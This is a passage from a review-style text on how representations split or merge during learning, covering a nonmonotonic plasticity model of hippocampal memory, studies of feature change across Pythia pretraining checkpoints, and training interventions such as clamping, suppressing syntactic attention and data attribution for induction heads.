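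Ritvo and colleagues fitted the parameters by hand, aiming to match the direction of each effect but not its size. They chose the U-shaped functions so that a moderately active competitor would lose its connections to the shared units, and they varied the parameters somewhat between the three simulations. They describe the model as an existence proof. It shows that the rule can produce these results without an error signal, but not that the brain produces them this way.

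### Fast, lopsided and anticorrelated

The model also makes three predictions that Ritvo and colleagues did not build in as goals. One is that splitting should be rapid. If the first trial only partly weakens the connections between the shared units and B's other units, the shared units become active again when the network is shown B, and the two memories may recover their overlap or merge. In the colour simulation, every split happened between the first and second rounds of training. Reducing the learning rate from 1 to 0.1 eliminated splitting in the other two simulations as well. Merging still happened at lower learning rates, because each small shift of B towards A makes B more active the next time.

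Brain data offer some support for this prediction. Ritvo and colleagues cite a study by Wanjia and colleagues (2021), who looked for the moment when participants could first confidently recall what went with each of two similar scenes. Around that moment, the scenes' patterns in part of the hippocampus abruptly became distinct. In the colour experiment, the exaggeration grew gradually over blocks of trials, but this could be an average of many sudden changes at different times, so a test needs to follow individual pairs.

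Splitting should also be lopsided, with only the first memory to become a moderately active competitor moving. In the example, B moves because it was the competitor on the first trial. Once B has moved away, it no longer becomes active when the network is shown A, so nothing pushes A to change. Merging can be lopsided too, as in the third row of the earlier table, or both memories can change. Testing whether splitting is lopsided requires scans of each item before and after learning, and Favila and colleagues scanned only afterwards.

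The third prediction is that the two patterns end up anticorrelated, meaning units active for one memory tend to be inactive for the other. If the hidden layer in the example has 30 units, two random sets of six would share 1.2 units on average, but A and B share none after they split. Their correlation falls from 0.17 to −0.25.

This happens in individual runs, and an average can hide it. Even in conditions where most pairs split, some merged because of random differences in the initial weights or the order of trials. If four-fifths of pairs reached a correlation of −0.25 and the rest merged completely, the average would be zero, although no pair had that value. Ritvo and colleagues therefore recommend looking for separate clusters of results. They also warn that a negative correlation in fMRI data can come from how researchers process the data, so recordings of individual neurons would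 be a better test.

### Image similarity in eight steps

A U-shaped rule can explain almost any single result if researchers are free to decide afterwards whether joint activity was low, moderate or high. Wammes, Norman and Turk-Browne (2022) reduced this freedom in *Increasing stimulus similarity drives nonmonotonic representational change in hippocampus* by testing a wide range of similarities in one experiment.

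They used an image-recognition network to create eight pairs of abstract images. They set the correlation between the two images' features in the network's upper layers to rise from 0 in the first pair to 1 in the eighth, while similarity in the lower layers stayed about the same. When 30 other people arranged the images by how similar they looked, they placed the two images in a pair closer together if their upper-layer correlation was higher.

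The learning analysis included 36 participants, who watched the images in a scanner while looking out for occasional grey squares. During the learning runs, the second image of a pair always followed the first, so the first image's representation could still be active when the second appeared. Wammes and colleagues also showed the images in random order before and after these runs to measure how the correlation within each pair had changed.

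The researchers had predicted the clearest curve in the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus where few neurons are active at once and competitors should therefore rarely become very active. The correlation there fell by about 0.09 at similarity levels 5 and 6. It did not fall reliably at lower levels, and its rise of 0.057 at level 8 was not statistically significant (p = 0.078). The value at level 8 was reliably higher than the dip, which counts against the simpler idea that more similar items always split more. The evidence is therefore stronger for the dip than for merging at high similarity.

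The overall fit was weak. Predictions from a curve constrained to have the expected shape correlated at 0.134 with the changes in the dentate gyrus (p = 0.022). This result would not be significant after a standard correction for the four hippocampal measures tested, although the correction is less necessary because the result was predicted in advance. The correlation in CA1, another part of the hippocampus, was nearly as large (0.116) but not significant, so the results don't show that the two areas differ.

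Wammes and colleagues also changed joint activity only indirectly, by varying visual similarity. *Hippocampal transformations occur along dimensions of memory interference* helps separate these two factors. It found that in a region combining the dentate gyrus with neighbouring CA3, scenes people tended to confuse in memory had less similar activity patterns, after controlling for how similar the scenes looked. This fits the idea that competition between memories drives splitting, though the study did not measure how active the competing memories were.

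Two other studies did measure it, with conflicting results. *Retrieval practice facilitates memory updating by enhancing and differentiating medial prefrontal cortex representations* fitted a U-shaped curve to the relation between a competing memory's activity during learning and its activity in a later test. This result came from a visual region and concerned the memory's strength, not its distance from another memory. Molitor and colleagues (2021) found that weaker competitors merged with the target memory and stronger ones split from it in a region including the dentate gyrus. Ritvo and colleagues acknowledge that this finding would be a problem for their model if other studies confirmed it.

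### Training people to activate two objects at once

A more direct test is to change joint activity itself. Peng, Wammes and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Inducing representational change in the hippocampus through real-time neurofeedback*, scanning 20 participants in five sessions each.

In the three middle sessions, participants watched an object, such as a bed, wobble on the screen. A classifier measured how strongly their brain activity, mainly in visual regions, resembled the pattern for another object, such as a chair. The stronger the resemblance, the less the bed wobbled and the more money participants earned. They knew the feedback depended on their performance, but not that the chair was involved. A table and a bench were the untrained pair, and half the participants had the pairs the other way round.

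Joint activity rose over the three sessions (p = 0.025). Afterwards, a classifier using hippocampal activity had more difficulty telling the trained objects apart, relative to the untrained pair (p = 0.041). The patterns had lost some of the features that distinguished the two objects, but had not reliably gained shared ones. Participants also became less sharp at judging whether a blend of the trained objects was a bed or a chair. This change was significant only for the trained pair, but the difference between the pairs was not significant (p = 0.242).

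Peng and colleagues trained the classifier on the first session and applied it to the last, so its accuracy could fall without a merger if the two patterns moved to new positions just as far apart. Their analysis of distinguishing features also used directions from the first session. Training a new classifier on the last session would help tell a merger from this kind of reorganisation. The untrained pair received no feedback training, so comparing it with the trained pair can't fully separate the effect of joint activity from that of the extra viewing and rewards.

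The U-shaped rule and Hebbian learning both predict that strong joint activity merges memories, so even a clear merger would not have favoured the U-shaped rule. Their predictions differ for moderate joint activity, which should split memories under the U-shaped rule and merge them slightly under Hebbian learning. Peng and colleagues did not test this case, because they rewarded participants for making the competitor as active as possible. They propose using the same method to keep the competitor's activity within a moderate range.

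### A supplement to error-driven learning

Other models of the hippocampus can separate similar memories without this rule, but only to a limited extent. *Evidence for complementary learning systems within the hippocampus* (Singh and Schapiro, 2026) reviews a model with two pathways, one that gives memories separate representations and one that gives related memories overlapping ones. The model does not currently make similar memories less alike than unrelated ones, but Singh and Schapiro suggest that adding nonmonotonic plasticity might let it do so.

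Ritvo and colleagues regard the rule as an additional way for the brain to reduce interference between memories, alongside error-driven learning. They left out errors to test whether the rule was sufficient on its own. The two kinds of learning may conflict. If a rule without targets merges two inputs that a task requires a network to distinguish, error-driven learning may have difficulty separating them again.

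Ritvo and colleagues suggest that the hippocampus could help to prevent this. It learns quickly enough for memories to split, while the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, probably learns too slowly to split them by this rule alone. Once two memories have distinct patterns in the hippocampus, feedback from there could strengthen their distinguishing features in the neocortex, which could then gradually learn to tell them apart. They left simulations of this process, and of the rule combined with error-driven learning, to future work.

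## What happens to features while a language model is pretrained?

A language model learns too many distinctions at once for researchers to list them in advance, as they could for the canary and the salmon. Instead, researchers extract features from each saved checkpoint and look for patterns in how the features appear, change and disappear. Most of this work uses Pythia, a family of language models with 154 public checkpoints each. The checkpoints cover the 143,000 steps of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large collection of text.

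### A burst of change around step 1,000

In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) fitted crosscoders to a middle layer of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B at 32 checkpoints. A crosscoder uses one list of features for all checkpoints. Most features followed one of two courses. Some already existed in the randomly initialised network, dropped and recovered suddenly around step 128, and then slowly faded. The others formed during training, mostly from about step 1,000 onwards, and most of them lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. This is close to the maximum, since a feature that formed at step 1,000 and survived to the end would cover 21 of the 32.

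The loss falls steeply before step 1,000, when few of these features exist. Ge and colleagues compared the model's predictions with simple statistics of the text and found that in this period the model mainly learned how common each token is and which tokens tend to follow which. This fits the linear theory's rule that networks learn strong regularities first, although Ge and colleagues did not measure how strong these regularities were relative to others.

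The features' directions before step 1,000 were also almost at right angles to those after it, which looks like a sharp turn. But this could partly be another sign of the features first appearing. The result is for features that formed during training, and before a feature forms, its decoder vector is very short and its direction may mean little.

Stecher and colleagues fitted separate autoencoders at steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000. They report that features emerged, died and reorganised about 40 times as fast in the first 1,000 steps as afterwards. The spacing of the checkpoints inflates this ratio. The first interval is 1,000 steps long and the second 9,000, so if refitting the autoencoders produced the same number of false births in each, the rate per step would fall ninefold without any change in the model. However, the counts fell as well as the rates. Counting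 each birth once for every sampled token that activated the new feature, they found 1.4 million births in the first interval and 0.29 million in the second for Pythia-410M. The early burst is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain.

### Did the learning-rate schedule cause the burst?

The burst coincides with a change in Pythia's learning rate, which rises steadily from the start of training to its peak at step 1,430, a phase known as warmup. Features might form around step 1,000 because the model has by then learned what they depend on, or because each update to its weights has become large enough.

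He and colleagues found a similar coincidence in the readout, the weight matrix that turns the last hidden layer into a score for every token. They combined six measures of change, such as how far the features' directions rotate, into a single score that is high only when several of them are high at once. In Pythia-160M, 1B and 6.9B, this score peaked in the window from step 512 to about step 1,600, which contains the end of warmup. As a check, they shifted the six curves in time independently, 200 times. The real peak stood out clearly from the shifted versions in the two smaller models (p = 0.005) and less clearly in the largest (p = 0.04). When they resampled the largest model's features, the score peaked in the same window in only 222 of 400 samples.

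Results from these three models can't separate the two explanations because the models share the same warmup. OLMo-2-7B has a different architecture, training data and learning-rate schedule, so it could have served as an independent check. Its score peaked between steps 9,000 and 28,000 (1–3% of the way through its main training stage), but the peak did not stand out clearly from the shifted versions (p = 0.12).

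He and colleagues therefore trained four small models of 31 million parameters each. Three differed only in the readout's learning rate, and the fourth had a warmup of 715 steps instead of 1,430. The median readout feature was strongest at step 128 with a quarter of the normal readout learning rate, at step 64 with the normal rate, and at step 32 with four times the normal rate. Halving the warmup left that peak at step 64.

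The checkpoints were too far apart for this result to rule out warmup as the cause. Suppose a feature peaks once the sum of the learning rates over all steps so far reaches a certain total. During warmup the rate is proportional to the step number $t$, so the sum grows as $t^2$. A fourfold learning rate should then halve the peak step, which matches the results. Halving the warmup only doubles the early learning rates, so the peak should move from step 64 to about step 45. The models had checkpoints at steps 32 and 64 but none in between, and each condition had only one training run, so a shift of this size could easily have gone unnoticed.

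The end of warmup probably doesn't trigger the change by itself. When He and colleagues measured the movement of the Pythia readouts directly, without a crosscoder, the largest movement came by step 512, when the learning rate was only about a third of its peak. The rising learning rate could still affect when the change happens. The experiment tracked only the readout, so it can't show whether warmup determines when features form in the hidden layers.

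### From word fragments to grammar

Bayazit and colleagues examined what the features do. They chose checkpoints at which grammatical accuracy or the middle layer's activations changed sharply. For Pythia-1B, they used the checkpoints after 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, or about steps 64, 512, 2,000 and 143,000. Accuracy on subject–verb agreement rose from about 50% (chance) at 128 million tokens to over 90% at 4 billion.

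They scored each feature by its effect on the choice between a right and a wrong word:

$$\mathrm{IE} = m(\text{feature removed}) - m(\text{feature present}), \qquad m = \log p(\text{wrong}) - \log p(\text{right}).$$

Suppose that a model gives the right verb "are" a probability of 0.6 and the wrong verb "is" a probability of 0.2. If removing a feature changes these to 0.5 and 0.3, then $m$ rises from −1.10 to −0.51, and the feature's indirect effect (IE) is 0.59. Bayazit and colleagues estimated these effects from gradients instead of removing every feature separately. To compare checkpoints, they divided the size of the effect at each checkpoint by the sum over all the checkpoints, so the shares add up to 1:

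| What activates the feature in Pythia-1B | Step 512 | Step 2,000 | Step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the fragment "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| the noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| nouns formed from verbs | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The important features at early checkpoints mostly responded to particular words or fragments, and those at later checkpoints to whole grammatical classes. This shift continued after accuracy had levelled off. OLMo-1B showed a similar trend over a longer period.

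The shares ignore the sign of an effect, so a feature with an effect of 0.5 at one checkpoint and −0.5 at another gets equal shares, even though it first helped and then hurt. They also depend on the rest of the model, so a feature's share can rise because later layers have started to use it, even if the feature itself is unchanged. He and colleagues showed how much the rest of the model can matter using Pythia-1B's hidden state for "The keys to the cabinet" at step 1,000. The readout from that step ranked "is" above "are", but the final readout gave the opposite order.

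Ge and colleagues found a similar order with a different method. In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the previous token formed mostly between training steps 1,000 and 5,000. Features that respond to a repeated sequence, or to a topic or context, formed mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. When a language model rated 100 features from Pythia-160M for complexity, features that formed later tended to score higher, but the correlation was only 0.309, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation.

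They also traced which features helped Pythia-160M match the verb to its subject in sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are". Features for plural nouns contributed first, and features that mark the end of a phrase like "near the desk" came later. At each checkpoint, a few dozen features were enough to disrupt or restore performance on agreement. On a harder task, finishing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", removing the top features hurt performance, but keeping only those features did not restore it.

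In the linear theory, broad distinctions are learned first only when they are the strongest. A common word can produce a stronger regularity than a grammatical class, so learning word fragments before grammatical classes is consistent with the theory. These studies don't confirm it, though, because none of them measured how strong these regularities were.

### Few confirmed splits or mergers

Most of these changes are not splits or mergers. The lengths of decoder vectors show features becoming stronger or weaker, and the shares show them becoming more or less important for a task. Stecher and colleagues also tracked whether features became broader or narrower. They ranked each feature by how many others were nested inside it, meaning that the other features were active mostly where it was active. A feature that moved up this ranking had become broader, and one that lost its nested features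 had become narrower. The table gives their counts in thousands, with each change counted once for every sampled token that activated the feature:

| | Steps 0–1,000 | Steps 1,000–10,000 | Steps 10,000–143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, broader | 1,000 | 63 | 265 |
| Pythia-160M, narrower | 339 | 154 | 268 |
| Pythia-410M, broader | 1,031 | 79 | 210 |
| Pythia-410M, narrower | 431 | 279 | 173 |

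Broadening dominated at first, and narrowing dominated in the second period. Stecher and colleagues call the narrowing "differentiation", but a feature can narrow without splitting. For example, a feature that stops responding to cats but still responds to dogs has narrowed. It has split only if a second feature, for cats, has separated from it.

Ge and colleagues describe one kind of change as feature splitting over time. Their largest crosscoder for Pythia-160M had several features for long passages of repeated text, each present at a different stage of training. But at almost every checkpoint after step 2,000 only one of them was present, so the features were replacing one another rather than splitting. The number of these features also grew with the size of the crosscoder's dictionary, from three in a dictionary of 6,144 features to eight in one of 98,304. The model may well have had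 a single feature whose responses changed gradually, which the larger dictionaries divided into more stages.

The best candidate for a merger comes from the multilingual model BLOOM-1B. After 6 billion training tokens, many of its important features, such as one for English main verbs, were specific to a single language. At later checkpoints, more of the important features responded to several languages, and Bayazit and colleagues describe the earlier features as merging into these. They also compared the ten most important features for number agreement in each language. The overlap between English, French, Spanish and Portuguese dipped at 55 billion tokens and was much higher by 341 billion, while Hindi and Arabic shared fewer features with the other languages.

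But some features served several languages from the first of these checkpoints. One feature for relative pronouns, such as "that" and "que", had shares of 0.35, 0.32 and 0.32. The overlap could therefore have grown because shared features became more important and single-language ones less so. To confirm a merger, researchers would need to follow an English feature and its French counterpart and show that their decoder vectors became more similar.

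Ge and colleagues also calculated a quantity that could reveal mergers across a whole layer. If $w_i$ is the decoder vector of feature $i$ and $\hat{w}_i$ is the same vector scaled to length 1, the feature's dimensionality is

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert w_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j(\hat{w}_i\cdot w_j)^2}.$$

Two equally strong features at right angles have a total dimensionality of 2, which falls to 1 if their directions merge. In both Pythia models, the total over all features fell early in training and rose again around step 1,000. But the total can also fall when no direction changes. If two features have a cosine of 0.1 and one weakens to a tenth of its strength, their total falls from 1.98 to 1.50. The dip could therefore come from features that existed before training fading.

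The evidence of reorganisation is better. Using each token's row of weights in Pythia-160M's readout, He and colleagues trained probes to recognise 35 categories of words, such as nouns for animals. The probes' median accuracy rose from 0.50 before pretraining to 0.87 at the end, and all 35 categories were detectable by step 1,000. The result held after controlling for word frequency, word length and the size of the weights.

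A second case came much later in training, in the last layer of Pythia-160M. Between steps 80,000 and 120,000, the effective number of dimensions its activations occupied fell from 84 to 28, and the largest activation fell from 108 to 15, while the average length of the activation vectors grew by more than half. Stecher and colleagues measured all three without an autoencoder, so the change was not an artifact of one. The model's loss kept falling smoothly, so a researcher watching only the loss would have missed the change. Stecher and colleagues did not report distances between inputs, so it is unknown which representations merged, if any.

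### The features that last

Stecher and colleagues followed 51 lasting features in Pythia-160M and 49 in Pythia-410M. By step 1,000, 73% of them had appeared in the smaller model and 59% in the larger, and about a third were weakly active before training. But the definition of a lasting feature favours those that appear early, because a feature had to be stable at four or more of the six checkpoints after step 0, and so had to appear by step 40,000. For Pythia-160M, requiring five checkpoints raised the share present by step 1,000 to 86%, and requiring all six raised it to 100%. Stecher and colleagues take this as further support for lasting features appearing early, but a feature present at all six checkpoints is present at step 1,000 by definition.

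They also tried to predict at step 1,000 which features would last, mainly from how broadly each one was active. The predictor reached an AUC of 0.80 for Pythia-160M and 0.83 for Pythia-410M. An AUC of 0.80 means that, given one feature that will last and one that won't, the predictor ranks the lasting one higher four times out of five. Picking out the lasting features was much harder, because they made up only 37 of the 3,198 active features in Pythia-160M at that step. Four of the predictor's top 37 choices lasted, compared with 0.4 expected by chance.

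To find out how much the finished models depend on these features, Stecher and colleagues replaced the activity of the whole group with its average and measured the rise in the loss. A rise of 0.90 means that the typical probability of the correct next token falls by a factor of about 2.5. They compared the lasting features with two control groups of about the same size. The "roots" were broad features that had not lasted, and the "leaves" had no other features nested inside them. The brackets give 95% intervals:

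| Features removed | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting features | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Roots that did not last | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Leaves | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

In Pythia-160M, the intervals for the effects of removing the lasting features and the roots overlap widely. A passage-by-passage comparison might still show a difference, since both groups were removed on the same 32 passages. In Pythia-410M, removing the lasting features clearly harms the model more than removing the roots. Removing the leaves also does more harm than removing the roots, although Stecher and colleagues had expected it to do almost none. They had matched the leaves to the lasting features by how often they were active, but had matched the roots only by layer and rank, so frequency might explain part of the gap between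 the lasting features and the roots. Removing the lasting features still does about twice as much harm as removing the leaves.

Nearly all of the increase in loss in Pythia-160M came from removing 19 lasting features that respond to things like damaged characters and fragments of Chinese or Japanese characters. Removing these raised the loss by 0.91, though the interval is very wide (0.06 to 2.55). Removing the other 32, which include most of the recognisable grammatical features, raised it by only 0.001.

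Stecher and colleagues also propose that later features develop around the lasting ones. By their count, the share of Pythia-160M's active features nested under a lasting feature, directly or through other features, rose from 31% at step 1,000 to 64% at the end. Much of this rise came from the loss of other features. Between steps 80,000 and 120,000, the share rose from 45% to 62%, but the number of nested features grew only from 1,396 to 1,415, while the total number of active features fell by 820. Of these losses, 573 were in the last layer, during the reorganisation described above. Nesting also doesn't show that a broad feature helped a narrower one to form.

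### What removing a feature from a finished model can't show

Ablating (removing) a feature measures how much a model depends on it now, but that dependence may have developed long after the feature formed. If a feature is present at step 1,000, the later layers have another 142,000 steps in which they can learn to rely on it, whatever caused it to form. Stecher and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence does not establish how the lasting features formed.

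Ablation can also make a feature look unimportant when it may have been essential earlier in training. For example, a feature for plural nouns might help a model learn a feature for plural subjects, which then replaces it. Removing the plural-noun feature from the finished model would have no effect, even though the plural-subject feature might not have formed without it. Nor can ablation show whether another feature would have done the same job if the plural-noun feature had never appeared.

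Replacing part of a finished model with an earlier version has a similar problem. When Stecher and colleagues gave the lasting features their directions from step 1,000, the loss rose by 0.96 in Pythia-160M and 0.61 in Pythia-410M, slightly more than when they removed the features. The finished model clearly depends on the final directions, but the early directions may have worked well at step 1,000, when the later layers were different.

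Repeating an ablation at every checkpoint would show when the model starts to depend on a feature, but not why the feature formed. To test a proposed cause, researchers have to change that cause during training and see whether the feature still appears. They have done this with induction heads, the attention heads that continue repeated sequences.

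## How can a training run be altered to test a proposed cause?

If a text contains "Anna Kowalski" and later "Anna" again, an induction head attends to the token after the first "Anna" and raises the probability of "Kowalski". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) defines these heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. The heads appear over a short stretch of training. At about the same time, the model gets better at in-context learning, which means using information in its prompt without changing its weights.

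Such a coincidence fits several causal claims, and each needs a different test:

| Claim about a cause X and a change Y | Training intervention | Result that fits the claim |
|---|---|---|
| X and Y occur together, but X doesn't cause Y | Change X | Y stays the same |
| X is necessary for Y | Prevent X throughout training | Y never appears |
| X is sufficient for Y | Add X to a run that would otherwise lack Y | Y appears |
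| X affects only the timing of Y | Delay X or bring it forward | Y shifts in time but reaches the same final level |

If researchers prevent X and Y hasn't appeared by the end of the run, X isn't necessarily required for Y, because Y may only be late. This may have happened in Yang's grokking runs without weight decay. X can be sufficient for Y only given the rest of the setup, since no single head does anything without the other layers.

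Removing a component after training shows only what the finished model depends on. For example, *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance at predicting artificial sequences when researchers switched off their induction heads. Switching off the same number of other heads had little effect.

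### Holding part of the network fixed

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) examines why induction heads appear so suddenly. The researchers trained a small two-layer transformer on sequences such as "picture A, label 0, picture B, label 1, picture A", where the right answer is 0. The pictures were handwritten characters, and the labels changed at random from one sequence to the next, so the network had to find the answer in the sequence itself. At first the loss plateaued while the network gave equal weight to the two labels it had just seen. Then accuracy rose quickly from 50% to almost 100% as induction heads formed.

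The circuit needs both layers. A previous-token head in the first layer copies information about each picture to the position of the label after it. An induction head in the second layer uses this information to find the label that followed the matching picture, and copies that label to the output.

Singh and colleagues found that removing one of the eight second-layer heads from the finished network hardly changed accuracy. Removing even the strongest head lowered it by only about one percentage point, although that head alone was enough for 98% accuracy. They then trained new networks with only one second-layer head switched on. All of them learned the task, but later than the full network did. This suggests that no particular head was necessary and that the extra heads only made learning faster.

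To explain the plateau, they used a method they call clamping. They held chosen activations at ideal values from the first step of training and let the rest of the network learn as usual. A small model shows why this is informative. Suppose that three parts of a circuit have strengths $a$, $b$ and $c$, and that the network works when their product is 1. Gradient descent on the squared error then gives

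$$\frac{da}{dt} = bc\,(1-abc),$$

and similar equations for $b$ and $c$. Each part learns slowly while the other two are weak. If all three start at 0.01, the product takes about 99 units of time to reach one half. With $c$ clamped at 1 it takes 4.6 units, and with both $b$ and $c$ clamped only 0.7. In the last case there is no plateau at all, because $a$ grows fastest at the very start. (The version in the paper uses vectors instead of single numbers.)

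A smooth loss curve under clamping therefore suggests that only one part was left to learn. The experiments used a network with a single active second-layer head:

| Clamped from the start | Left to learn | What the loss did |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | everything | long plateau, then a sudden fall |
| attention to the previous token | everything else | much the same |
| whole first-layer step | matching pictures, copying labels | fall lasted less than half as long |
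| copying labels | first-layer step, matching pictures | short plateau, fall lasted about a quarter as long |
| first-layer step and copying labels | matching pictures | nearly smooth fall |
| first-layer step and matching pictures | copying labels | smooth fall |

Singh and colleagues conclude that three sub-circuits cause the sudden change by delaying one another: the first-layer step, the matching of pictures and the copying of labels. They tested whether these parts were separate by changing the training data. Adding more kinds of character slowed the matching but not the copying, and adding more labels slowed the copying but not the matching. Both changes delayed the full circuit. This is better evidence than the loss curves alone, because matching and copying responded to different changes in the data.

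Clamping the matching throughout training showed that label copying develops smoothly when the other parts already work. When the researchers instead took checkpoints from a normal run, made the matching perfect at each one and measured the loss, copying seemed to develop suddenly.

Clamps can have side effects too. The first-layer clamp kept apart two kinds of information that normally overlap, which made the task somewhat easier. Forcing every first-layer head to attend to the previous token made learning much slower, perhaps because some of those heads normally help with copying. When the team fixed weights instead of activations, using first-layer weights from a trained network, the second layer learned much faster if both layers had started from the same seed. Two first layers can do the same job but store the result in different directions, and the second layer has to learn which directions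 to read.

### Suppressing an internal structure

Supplying a perfect part shows what its slow development was delaying, but to find out whether a network needs the part, researchers have to keep it from forming. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues did this in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) with BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words. During normal training, some of BERT's heads suddenly start to attend to grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. Soon afterwards, the model gets much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

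Correlations between runs gave no support for a causal link. Across 25 seeds, models with more of this syntactic attention did not have better grammar or a lower loss. Chen and colleagues therefore added a term to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{words}} + \lambda\sum_{(i,j)}\gamma(i,j).$$

Here $L_{\text{words}}$ is the usual loss for hidden words, the sum covers grammatically linked pairs of words, and $\gamma(i,j)$ is the strongest attention that any head pays between the two. A positive $\lambda$ suppresses syntactic attention and a negative one promotes it. The table gives averages over three seeds. The grammar score is the share of sentence pairs in which the model prefers the acceptable sentence, so chance is 0.5:

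| Syntactic attention | Loss, 100,000 steps | Grammar, 100,000 steps | Loss, 300,000 steps | Grammar, 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| normal | 1.77 | 0.74 | 1.55 | 0.75 |
| promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 2.17 | 0.77 |
| suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 1.76 | 0.62 |
| suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 1.55 | 0.76 |

Suppressing syntactic attention throughout training prevented the sudden improvement in grammar. Chen and colleagues call syntactic attention necessary for grammatical ability, which is slightly too strong because the suppressed models still scored above chance, but it does seem necessary for normal performance. Promoting it did not clearly improve grammar and made the model worse overall. The lack of correlation across seeds could mean that a model needs only a certain amount of syntactic attention and that all 25 models had enough.

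Brief suppression had the opposite effect. After 3,000 steps without syntactic attention, the structure appeared earlier and more strongly than usual, and the loss at 100,000 steps was slightly lower. By 300,000 steps there was no significant difference. The advantage at 100,000 steps may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the 3,000-step duration from several for its low loss at that point.

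Longer suppression did lasting damage. The suppressed models' loss had a separate sudden drop at around step 6,000, as they learned to rely more on distant words. The longer the penalty continued past this point, the weaker the usual burst of syntactic attention was after the penalty ended, until no burst appeared. Models did worst when the penalty ended during the drop. The same intervention can therefore change only the timing or change the outcome, depending on how long it lasts.

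### Removing or adding training data

A penalty acts on a structure directly and can't show which data normally produce it. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, looked for the training text that leads to induction heads in four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. Testing a million passages one at a time would take a million training runs, so they first estimated each passage's influence:

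$$I(z) = -\nabla f^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla L(z).$$

$\nabla L(z)$ is the gradient of the loss on passage $z$, and the matrix $H$ describes how the loss curves as the weights of one chosen head change. $-H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$ estimates how those weights would move if the passage counted slightly more in training. Multiplying this by $\nabla f$, where $f$ measures how strongly the head promotes the right token in repeated sequences, estimates the resulting change in $f$.

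The estimate is only a guide to which passages to test, so the researchers retrained the models, keeping the original data order and seeds, and either ignored the gradients from the most influential passages or added extra copies of them. These passages made up roughly a tenth of the data from the period when the heads form. Removing them delayed or weakened the heads, and repeating them made the heads form sooner. Removing or repeating the same number of random passages had almost no effect.

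Many of the most influential passages were highly repetitive, such as computer code, mathematical formatting and strings of meaningless characters. To test whether repetition explains the whole effect, Chen, Luo and Pan built a control set with the same repeated pairs and triples of tokens, matched for subject area and variety. The control set had a weaker effect than the passages they had selected, so the influence score reflects more than simple repetition.

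They also had a language model write programs that generate artificial text with similar patterns. Adding this text raised the induction score (the head's attention to the correct earlier token) by about 0.05 in every model. In the smallest model, it rose from 0.432 to 0.485 by the end of the period they studied.

But models trained with and without the influential passages eventually reached similar scores. Even when the researchers ignored 95% of the passages during the critical period, the head continued to strengthen. The influential passages therefore mainly change how fast induction heads form, and the heads can form without them.

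Biderman and colleagues point out that researchers can use data attribution to study either how each example affected one particular run or what would happen if they reshuffled the data and trained again. Chen, Luo and Pan kept the original order, so their experiments mainly address the first question. In a further test, they replaced influential passages from steps 1,400–1,500 with influential passages from much earlier or later. The replacements worked better than random text, which suggests that order matters little here.

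### Training without a reward for copying

Chen, Luo and Pan also found that in-context learning improved when induction heads formed sooner and worsened when they formed later. They present this as causal evidence that the heads support in-context learning. They measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss is for tokens late in a passage than for tokens near the start. But repetitive text could affect this measure directly, and the measure may be too narrow.

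Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested the link by changing the loss. They trained a billion-parameter model and left out of the loss every token that completes a pair already seen in the passage. If "Anna Kowalski" appears twice, for example, the second "Kowalski" is left out. This excluded 31.7% of tokens. As a control, they trained another model with the same number of randomly chosen tokens left out of the loss. After 5,000 steps, accuracy at continuing repeated random sequences was 93.7% for the normal model, 93.5% for the control and 13.3% for the model not trained to complete repeated pairs.

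The model that copied poorly could still learn from examples in its prompt. It averaged 19.5%, against 20.6% for the normal model, on 34 tasks that require supplying an answer rather than copying one, such as naming a country's capital. When the researchers kept the right answer out of the examples, it averaged 22.1%, against 15.1% for the normal model.

Strong copying is therefore not necessary for this kind of in-context learning. The model still had some weak induction heads, so the experiment can't show that a model with none would do as well. The main comparison also used one seed for each model.

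Şahin and colleagues found that a loss-based measure much like the one in *Mechanistic Data Attribution* mostly reflects copying. On tokens that copying can't predict, the normal model's score did not improve suddenly. The data experiments therefore link induction heads to copying, but provide little evidence about in-context learning more broadly.

### Changing the weights, data, loss or optimiser

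Many of the experiments in earlier sections changed a setting of the whole run instead of one structure. Such changes are easy to make, but each affects several things at once:

| Setting | What else changes | A more informative comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weight scale | starting distances, length of the loss plateau | in a ReLU network, multiply one layer's weights and offsets by a positive factor and divide the next layer's weights by it |
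| Amount of data | number of steps per epoch, coverage of the task | use the same number of steps, and vary which cases the data cover while keeping their number fixed |
| Loss function | size of the gradients, when learning stops | measure both runs with the same error score |
| Optimiser | speed of training, type of solution | compare the runs at equal loss |

The first remedy works because the factor passes unchanged through the ReLU, so the network starts with the same output and loss. Only the balance between the layers differs, and van Rossem and Saxe's theory predicts that this balance affects whether a merger is complete. The raw distances in that layer change by the same factor, so researchers have to compare scaled distances.

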